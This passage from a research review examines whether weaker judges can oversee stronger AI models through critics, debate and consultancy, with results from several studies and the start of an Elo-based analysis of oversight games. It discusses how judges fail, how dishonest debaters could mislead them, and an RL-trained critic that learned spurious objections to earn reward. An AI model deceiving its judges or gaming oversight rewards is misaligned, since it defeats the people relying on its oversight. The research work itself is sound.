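For example, suppose that a policy and a verifier each answer 400 of 500 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 320 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 7, so they agree 65% of the time and $\kappa_p$ is 0. If they instead agree on 400 questions, including 50 where they give the same wrong answer, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. The verifier's solve rate is 80% in both cases, but if it checks the policy by solving each question and comparing answers, it would accept about 7 of the policy's 100 errors in the first case and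 50 in the second.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity ($\kappa_p$). Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

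Lu and colleagues used 37 models and nine benchmarks to compare more directly how models check their own answers, those of their own family, and those of other families. Verifiers that were better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. For the strongest models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, verifier gain was largest when they checked other families, smaller within their own family, and close to zero when they checked themselves.

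Some of that difference may be due to strength rather than family. These models were the best solvers in the study, so checking their own family meant checking strong solvers, whose errors are harder for any verifier to catch. Lu and colleagues also suggest that self-checking adds little when a model has already checked its work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This could also explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older models, found that self-verification improved with pre-training compute.

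Similarity seems to matter even among pairs from different families. Lu and colleagues compared the text of the models' solutions and found that verifiers accepted more errors from policies whose solutions resembled their own. They then measured similarity by the likelihood a verifier assigns to each token of a policy's solution, adjusted for how predictable that policy's text is overall. For each unit of this measure, the rate of accepted errors rose by 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them, while verifier gain fell by 0.183 across families and rose by 0.043 within them. The families also overlap, because the study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so an unrelated verifier might do better than the cross-family averages indicate.

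The most relevant evidence on whether critics keep pace with the models they review comes from comparing models before and after post-training, which teaches them to answer questions and, for Qwen3, to reason. Post-training raised Qwen3's solve rate by 35.4% on average. It made the models much better at checking other families' answers, but they also accepted more of their own errors. A model used as both policy and critic could therefore improve at both jobs on public tests while catching a smaller share of its own mistakes. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to the 2026 judge-and-critic experiments that pair models from one family.

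A small checker can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the model it checks. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, which had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models. The larger models gained most on tasks where their errors had overlapped least with the smaller models' errors. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy.

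Choosing a critic from another company may become less effective over time. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Harder questions explain little of this, since overlap was only slightly higher on them. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it. When two good models both answer a mislabelled question correctly, they are counted as sharing an error, and such questions make up more of the apparent errors as real ones become rarer.

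## Weak judges hearing stronger debaters: the 2024 experiments

Two studies in 2024 tested whether a weak judge does better when stronger models argue about the answer. Both used debate, a procedure that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and then a judge picks an answer. Each debater critiques the other's answer, so the critic is as strong as the model it reviews, and the judge is weaker than both.

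### A story that the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words and could quote from the story. A program marked quotations that matched the text as verified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the main debaters, so their only advantage over it was access to the story.

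*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design. Debate helped the judges in that study when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The paper also introduced the usual baseline, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Khan and colleagues had the consultant defend the correct answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the rest.

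| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between the scores of a judge with no help and one with the text, while consultancy closed about 13%.

The human judges, 21 people who gave 953 verdicts, were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues reviewed all of these errors and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the truthful debater had chosen poor quotations. Most debate errors therefore came from the critic's performance, and a better critic would probably have prevented many of them. Letting the judge ask the debaters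 questions made no difference.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

To see what happens as debaters improve, the researchers made 20 from four models. Some wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. The researchers ran a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating for persuasiveness, based only on how often it won, regardless of whether it was right.

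Debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

Part of this contrast is built into the arithmetic. Let $w_c$ be how often the judge believes a consultant who defends the correct answer, and $w_i$ how often it believes one who defends the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy is

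$$\frac{w_c + (1 - w_i)}{2}.$$

If optimisation raises $w_c$ from 90% to 95% and $w_i$ from 50% to 65%, the consultant wins more often but accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. A consultant that the judge always believed would bring accuracy down to 50%. Two debaters cannot both win more often, because the judge has to choose between them. The rise in accuracy with debate is therefore the more informative result. It resembles the rising diagonal of the 2022 summarisation grid, where critic and policy grew together.

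The same figures give a rough idea of how much weaker than its opponent a truthful critic could be and still win most debates. By the Elo formula, an accuracy of 75.6% between equal debaters means that defending the correct answer was worth about 196 points. If that advantage carried over to unequal pairs, a truthful debater rated 100 points below its opponent would still win about 63% of the time. This is probably optimistic, since less persuasive debaters gained less from defending the correct answer.

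### A gap in information and a gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether debate also helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. All these models are now long out of date.

| Task | What the judge lacks | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
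|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (three tasks) | The text, and sometimes ability | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Mathematics by program, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions (five tasks) | Ability, if anything | Better | Slightly better, no different or worse, depending on the judge |
| Questions with images (one task, strongest judge only) | Nothing | Better | No significant difference |

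A quotation can give the judge missing information. In one of the stories, a man named Gorb pretends to be an alien to get a job, and the question is what the narrator thinks of him. A debater can quote the narrator dismissing Gorb as a fraud. The judge is able to understand the line and only needed to see it.

A gap in ability differs from a gap in information because the debaters have no missing facts to give the judge. In one of the logic tasks, the judge and debaters see the same list of statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and the question is what follows from them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on this task in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error. The truthful debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not make use of this. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so a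 weaker judge could well have had more trouble.

This distinction explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. When Khan and colleagues varied what the judge saw, it was most accurate with only the debaters' quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Much of the benefit of debate in their experiment therefore came from showing the judge pieces of the text, and the arguments mostly helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

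Their appendix also reports trials without a hidden text, and the results agree with those from Google DeepMind. A GPT-4 judge that heard GPT-4 debaters did worse than GPT-4 alone on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions. On very hard science questions, the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case, so a judge could learn little from them.

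The judges also differ in what they know at the start. A judge that cannot see the story has to guess, so almost any reliable evidence will help, whereas one that can see the whole question may already have the right answer, and a debater with a clever argument can persuade it to change its mind.

An argument can sometimes narrow a gap in ability by reducing a hard problem to a step the judge can check. In 2022, critiques of a single digit did this for long sums. Elasky and colleagues later found similar gains on code and logic, with a critic that was free to agree with the answer.

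People may also lack knowledge that no available document contains. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below chance because about half of them held a false belief about the topic, and they ended only slightly above chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Two years after the 2024 experiments, and with models several generations newer, debate still did not reliably help judges that could see the whole question.

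### Weaker judges, the same debaters

The Google DeepMind study used the same debaters with different judges, which shows how weak a judge can be and still benefit from debate. The table compares debate with the judges' unaided answers.

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Reading, text hidden from the judge | Mathematics, logic, science and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
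| GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (roughly equal) | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from copies of itself. On that view, debaters help a judge that is weaker than they are but still able to follow them. This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The gain for GPT-3.5 had a p-value of 0.037. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about one time in seven.

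The hidden-story experiment gives some evidence that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate. Stronger model judges benefited more from the same debates, and human judges benefited most. GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, but GPT-4-Turbo did not. Longer debates give a truthful critic more chances to expose an error, but they are also harder for a weak judge to follow.

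The judges may have done poorly partly because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a little training in judging debates would help. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict did not help, and sometimes made their verdicts worse. The researchers suggest that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning in the debate.

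### Consultants that must defend a false answer

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but this comparison may overstate debate's advantage. A consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a much worse adviser than a model that says what it believes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. In practice, though, that model has usually chosen its own answer. Kenton and colleagues concede that the baseline is probably weak, and describe it as a worst case of RLHF in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

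In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which side to argue. Developers would train it to be as convincing as possible and then accept whichever answer it chose. If the best argument for the correct answer convinces the judge more than the best argument for the wrong one, even a consultant that wanted to deceive would earn the most reward by defending the correct answer. If the wrong answer is equally easy to defend, a deceptive consultant can choose it without losing reward, whereas the judge would be right half the time if the side were assigned. Roger replies that nobody should consult a model on such a question.

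One commenter objected that true arguments may have no such advantage when nobody answers them. A model can argue plausibly both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who isn't a mathematician might accept either argument alone. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. A researcher who had used assigned sides replied that supervisors would want to concentrate on cases where the model errs, which would bring the mix back towards half and half.

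Kenton and colleagues tested a version of the idea on the sessions they already had. They kept the consultancies where the consultant was assigned the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. This "open" consultant was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a hidden text and 71% of those with images. For open debate, they treated the debater defending the model's own answer as the policy and its opponent as the critic.

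Debate no longer had an advantage in overall accuracy. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the reading tasks, and at least as accurate on the others. But they believed the open consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones. An invented example with 100 answers, 84 of them right, shows how judges can reject more wrong answers in debate without being more accurate overall.

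| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 84 | 76 | 67 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 75% |
| Youden's $J$ | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A user who wants one answer and has reason to think the model is honest would do best to accept its answer, which is right 84% of the time. For training, the higher $J$ of open debate matters more, and it comes from the judge rejecting wrong answers after hearing the critic.

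### No training on the judge's verdicts

Neither study trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The debaters were ordinary models following a prompt, but the theory behind debate predicts accurate verdicts only after training has taught both sides to argue as well as they can. Both studies tried a simpler substitute for training, picking the most persuasive of several arguments, and got conflicting results. In the hidden-story experiment, this led to more accurate verdicts. At Google DeepMind, choosing the best of four arguments raised the debaters' ratings but did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

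The models had also been trained earlier to be honest, which makes them worse at arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded. The researchers chose stories partly because a long text offers quotations for either side. In experiments without such texts, a judge may have been right because the dishonest debater conceded. Michael and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their human debaters, who may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Training on verdicts would reward a model for finding those strategies, but it would also reward its opponent for exposing them. Inference-only experiments cannot show which skill would improve faster.

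The same uncertainty applies to open consultancy. Roger gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on the hidden-story questions. In a discussion of the Google DeepMind results, he said he most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and checks whether it starts to defend answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to argue for.

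## When one critique helps a weaker judge: code, logic and mathematics in 2026

The 2024 experiments did not settle when a critic helps a weaker judge that can see the whole problem. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and found that a critic helped the judge considerably in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. They concluded that a critic gives the judge a "usable advantage" only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

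### A critic that may agree

The stronger model in each pair, the policy, writes a program for a competition problem or fills in the missing grid of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. Nobody assigns the critic a side. A weaker model from the same family then labels the answer correct or incorrect.

The judge labels answers in four formats:

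- Answer only: the judge sees the problem and the policy's answer.
- Consultancy: the policy also defends its answer in two rounds of speeches.
- One critique: the judge sees the answer and the critic's opening statement.
- Debate: policy and critic also exchange two rounds of speeches after the opening statement.

The main comparison is between debate and consultancy. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

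| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Policy's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
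| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI. For the last two pairs, the experiment could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller benefit is possible.

### The critic has to beat the judge

Solve rates don't explain which judges benefited from the critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles and benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not. The difference in solve rate between policy and judge doesn't explain it either. It was 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, which gained, and 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair and 13.2 for the smaller Qwen pair, neither of which gained.

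Elasky and colleagues also reject the generator-verifier gap as a predictor. It was positive in all five pairs, including the two without a gain, so a model can be better at checking than at solving and still not help a judge. However, the gap calculated from their verdict counts was 11 and 12 points in those two pairs and 16, 18 and 28 points in the others. A cut-off at 14 points would have sorted all five pairs correctly, so the data do not rule the gap out as a predictor.

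The pairs differ more in the critic's lead over the judge, and that lead should matter. The next table compares how well the judge and the critic classify the policy's answers. The critics' scores are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers they endorsed.

| Pair | Judge, answer only | Critic | Critic's lead | Judge after one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.856 | +19 points | 0.846 |
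| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.898 | +18 points | 0.896 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.741 | +12 points | 0.761 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.792 | 0.731 | −6 points | 0.769 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.735 | +1 point | 0.752 |

The critics in the Opus and gpt-oss pairs were about equally good, classifying 78% and 80% of answers correctly, and each marked about half of the wrong ones as correct. The Opus critic helped because Opus 4.5 did even worse alone. The gpt-oss critic did not help because gpt-oss-20B, with about a sixth of the critic's parameters, was already better at checking answers. A mediocre critic can therefore be useful if the judge is worse, but being as strong as the policy does not guarantee that a critic will help a good judge.

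Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the 122B model, so that one model served as policy, critic and judge. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. After debate, which includes a critic, the small judge was about as accurate as the large one (0.833 and 0.837), but the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 with the small judge to 0.805 with the large one.

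### Testing a pair before deployment

Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before they use a critic to label answers. The developer takes a labeled sample of the policy's answers, has the judge classify them without help, has the critic agree or disagree with each one, and compares their macro-F1. If the critic scores higher, the developer runs short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

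The next table shows the comparison for two of the pairs, with the published rates converted into counts per 1,000 answers. Some columns add up to 1,001 because of rounding.

| | Qwen3.5-122B, critic | Qwen3.5-35B, judge alone | gpt-oss-120B, critic | gpt-oss-20B, judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 702 | 690 | 647 | 640 |
| Right answers rejected | 35 | 47 | 30 | 37 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 192 | 93 | 151 | 193 |
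| Wrong answers accepted | 72 | 170 | 173 | 130 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

For the Qwen critic, the F1 score is $2 \times 702/(2 \times 702 + 72 + 35) = 0.93$ on right answers and $2 \times 192/(2 \times 192 + 72 + 35) = 0.78$ on wrong ones, which average to 0.86. This pair passes because the critic rejects twice as many wrong answers as the judge alone. The gpt-oss pair fails because the critic rejects fewer wrong answers than the judge, so the developer can avoid paying to run it.

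A small sample is enough to detect a large gain from one critique. For the larger Qwen pair, the confidence interval for that gain was about ±4 points with 976 problems. With 100 problems it would be about ±12 points, so a sample that size would probably be enough to detect a gain of 19 points but not one of 5.

The result also depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the policy's defence and to construct an independent test of the answer. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's unaided score rose from 0.661 to 0.746, which cut the critic's lead to about 11 points. Debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more robust estimate. With the simpler prompt and the larger judge, that gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's unaided score from 0.792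 to 0.723, but the critic still didn't help. A developer who tests only one prompt may therefore credit the critic with an improvement that could be had by changing the prompt.

The labels also have to be right. In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, judges accepted 90% of the programs labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this mainly to faulty specifications and tests. One problem asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge rightly accepted them, and the benchmark counted the verdicts as errors. An automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 problems.

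There may be no reliable labels for research proposals or long plans, where a critic would be most valuable. A developer would then have to assume that the critic's lead on code carries over to these tasks, which nobody has shown.

### Checking the critic or copying it

One programming problem asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, but the policy's program ruled out only sums below $n$. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, retraced the examples in the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct lower bound, so the judge could check that bound and one small input instead of the whole program. The judge derived the bound again, then traced the program with three nodes and a requested sum of 3. The program built a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5, so the judge rejected it.

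In the gpt-oss pair, a correct objection had no effect. The policy's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic identified this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge's table of checks listed 0 as a special case in the program, which had no such case, and the judge dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to measure how common each behaviour was. In the three pairs that gained, the judge did some checking of its own in at least 91% of the reviewed cases with a critic. In the other two pairs, judges checked less often when a critic was present. The rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

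This evidence for the second condition is weaker than the evidence for the first. No person verified the reviewer's labels. Both conditions also failed in each pair that showed no gain, so the experiment can't show what happens when a critic has a clear lead but the judge doesn't check its claims. Such a judge might do well just by believing the critic.

In their June update, Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the benefit probably comes from this kind of "rubber stamping". In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of answers in a class that it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0, so this judge rejected some bad critiques. Part of the drop would occur even without copying, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, where an unaided judge would also struggle.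 But the drop was at least as large in this pair as in the two pairs whose judges supposedly failed to check the critiques. That is some evidence against the second condition, although Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the pairs because each critic erred on a different set of problems.

Checking can also do harm when the judge does it badly. In one case, the policy and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, overruled them by inventing a bug that the preceding line of code ruled out. A small experiment in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* also suggests that checking can do harm. Its judges heard debates about fictional worlds. They could not read the descriptions of those worlds, but could ask a few factual questions of another model that had the text. A 70-billion-parameter judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates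 when it could ask no questions, 9.4% with two questions and 5.3% with five. Sometimes the model with the text wrongly denied a true claim. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and trusted the rest of the argument.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. Wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers in the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% in the Gemini pair, and from 27.7% to 18.5% in the Opus pair. The share of right answers that judges rejected changed by less than 3 percentage points.

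The comparison with consultancy hides a different effect in the Opus pair. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it was too strict, and the right answers it rejected made up 21.0% of the total. After the policy's defence this fell to 2.5%, but the judge also accepted more wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, one critique raised the share of right answers that Opus 4.5 accepted by 33 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 8.5 points. A critic that is free to agree can therefore help an overly strict judge by endorsing good answers.

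The critics erred mostly by missing flaws, wrongly endorsing between 7% and 20% of all answers. They objected to right answers in less than 2% of cases on the puzzles, but 3% to 11% on code. Elasky and colleagues think the difference comes from how easily a judge can expose a false objection. A made-up rule for a puzzle will usually contradict one of the worked examples, but a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that does not run it. In one such case, the critic left out a line that updates a counter, concluded that a correct program would fail, and repeated the mistake after the policy pointed it out.

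### Rebuttals added nothing measurable

The critic's opening statement accounted for all the measurable benefit. In the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict without the later speeches in 94 to 99% of cases. The larger Qwen pair scored 0.846 after one critique and 0.833 after the full debate, which cost 5.9 cents per problem instead of 2.1. In the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance, without making the judge more accurate overall.

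Giving the judge more text from the policy's side did not help either. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended another answer. The larger Qwen pair's score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which was within the noise, and the smaller pair's fell from 0.694 to 0.638. The benefit on code therefore seems to come from an independent check rather than extra computation.

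Rebuttals might still be useful in training. The models had no practice at debating, and Elasky and colleagues note that training might teach them to make better use of the later rounds.

### In mathematics, the baseline decides the result

The June update added olympiad-style mathematics problems, 721 to 745 for each of three pairs. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format.

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
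|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points in the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 in the gpt-oss pair. The smaller Qwen pair's 3.4 points were not a reliable gain. Across code, puzzles and mathematics, debate therefore improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task, and made no clear difference in three. (The post's text mentions only two without an effect, but its table contains three.)

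The gain for gpt-oss disappears when the baseline is the judge that sees only the answer. That judge scored 0.750, compared with 0.746 after a debate. The policy's defence had lowered the judge's score by about 7 points, and the critic only reversed that drop. In the smaller Qwen pair, the judge scored 5 points lower after a full debate than with no argument.

Answer-only judging is the more relevant baseline for a developer, who can leave out the policy's defence. One-sided argument did not help people either in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where human judges were right 51.25% of the time before hearing a single expert and 48.75% afterwards. Against the stricter answer-only baseline, a critique clearly raised the judge's score in four of the eight combinations: the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and the Gemini and Opus pairs on puzzles.

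The mathematics scores may understate how good the critiques were. In May, Elasky and colleagues had called mathematics problems with a single final answer a poor test of debate, because models often reached the right number through illogical steps. A critic that rejects such an answer because it found a real flaw in the argument is counted as wrong. The researchers collected olympiad problems from the preceding few months, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and found the same problem. They would prefer to grade each step of a solution against a rubric, which would also give critics specific claims to dispute.

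### Was it a debate at all?

The commenter who suspected that macro-F1 favours debate, and who had worked on earlier debate experiments, also asked for results in plain accuracy, which does not have this bias. Elasky and colleagues replied that on code, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for the Gemini pair and 10.9 for the Opus pair. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 5.0 points for gpt-oss and only 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair, although that pair's macro-F1 had risen by 15.5. All five increases in accuracy were statistically significant, so macro-F1 did not create the effect, but it made the effect look much larger in mathematics.

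The same commenter said that the procedure "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model given some help with marking. The commenter added that research on overseeing stronger models should test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they hope to train models under both cooperative and adversarial rules. In their proposed cooperative game, the policy and critic compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, both lose reward if the answer is wrong and earn nothing if it is right.

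*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training runs with an adversarial critic, which was always rewarded for getting the answer rejected. The policy's answers improved, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct answers.

The objection is serious if the purpose is to supervise models that nobody fully trusts. In the three pairs that gained, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a developer could have skipped the judge and taken the critic's verdict directly. The reason to keep a judge is that it might catch the critic's mistakes or dishonesty, and the larger Qwen judge's recall of 0.466 when its critic was wrong is not encouraging. The experiment is good evidence that an honest critic can pass on its ability to a weaker judge, but it provides little evidence about dishonest critics,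 because these critics had no incentive to mislead.

Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. The three pairs that gained were the most capable overall, and two of them worked on puzzles while both failures were on code, so general capability or the type of task could explain part of the split. The judge and critic in every pair came from the same family. Another commenter suggested that this might help, because related models may understand each other's arguments better, or hurt, because they may overlook the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought they were more likely to overlook the same errors, as the overlap of errors within families would suggest, and promised to test pairs from different families. If they are right, a critic from another family could help a judge even without a higher score, as long as it catches errors the judge misses.

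## Oversight success as a function of an Elo gap

Experiments with five pairs of models can show whether a critic helped in each pair, but not how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the models grows. In 2025, Engels and colleagues at MIT tried to estimate this by having 14 language models play oversight games against one another. They fitted curves to the win rates and used the curves to predict how often a weaker model would succeed in overseeing a much stronger one.

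The overseer is called the Guard and its opponent Houdini, after the escape artist. In most of the games the Guard has to reach a verdict, so it corresponds to a judge, and the Elo gap is between the judge and the models it judges.

By the Elo formula, a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins with probability $1/(1 + 10^{400/400}) = 1/11$, or about 9%. Its chance of winning is 24% with a 200-point deficit and 1% with an 800-point deficit. Elo measures playing strength on a logarithmic scale (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022), so every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the Guard by ten.

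These figures don't answer the question, because a model's general rating is not its rating as an overseer. A model that is 400 points weaker in general may be only slightly worse at spotting a lie, or it may be hopeless at it. Engels and colleagues therefore measured skill at each game separately and examined how it depends on general ability.

### Flat, then rising, then flat

In each game, the researchers had every model play as Guard against every model as Houdini. They then gave each model a rating in each role, chosen so that the predicted win rates best matched the actual ones, and compared these game ratings with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena.

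They expected a model's game rating $E$ to depend on its general rating $g$ in three stages:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $m$ points of skill at the game. Above $g_2$, more general ability adds no skill, just as a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve.

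The researchers tested this shape with a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and all three stages appeared. The weakest models often failed to produce legal moves, skill rose with general ability among the models in the middle, and the strongest models played perfectly, so more general ability could not improve their play.

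A plateau could hurt oversight if the Guard reaches it while Houdini is still improving, because all further progress would then help Houdini. If Houdini plateaus first, the Guard can catch up.

On the rising part of both curves, the slopes decide what happens. Let the Guard's game rating be $a_G + m_G\,g$ and let Houdini, whose general rating is $\Delta$ points higher, have a game rating of $a_H + m_H\,(g + \Delta)$. The Guard's lead in the game is then

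$$E_G - E_H = (a_G - a_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H\,\Delta.$$

The last term is how much the Guard loses when Houdini pulls ahead. The middle term is the effect of both models improving while the gap between them stays the same. It favours the Guard only if the Guard's slope is steeper than Houdini's.

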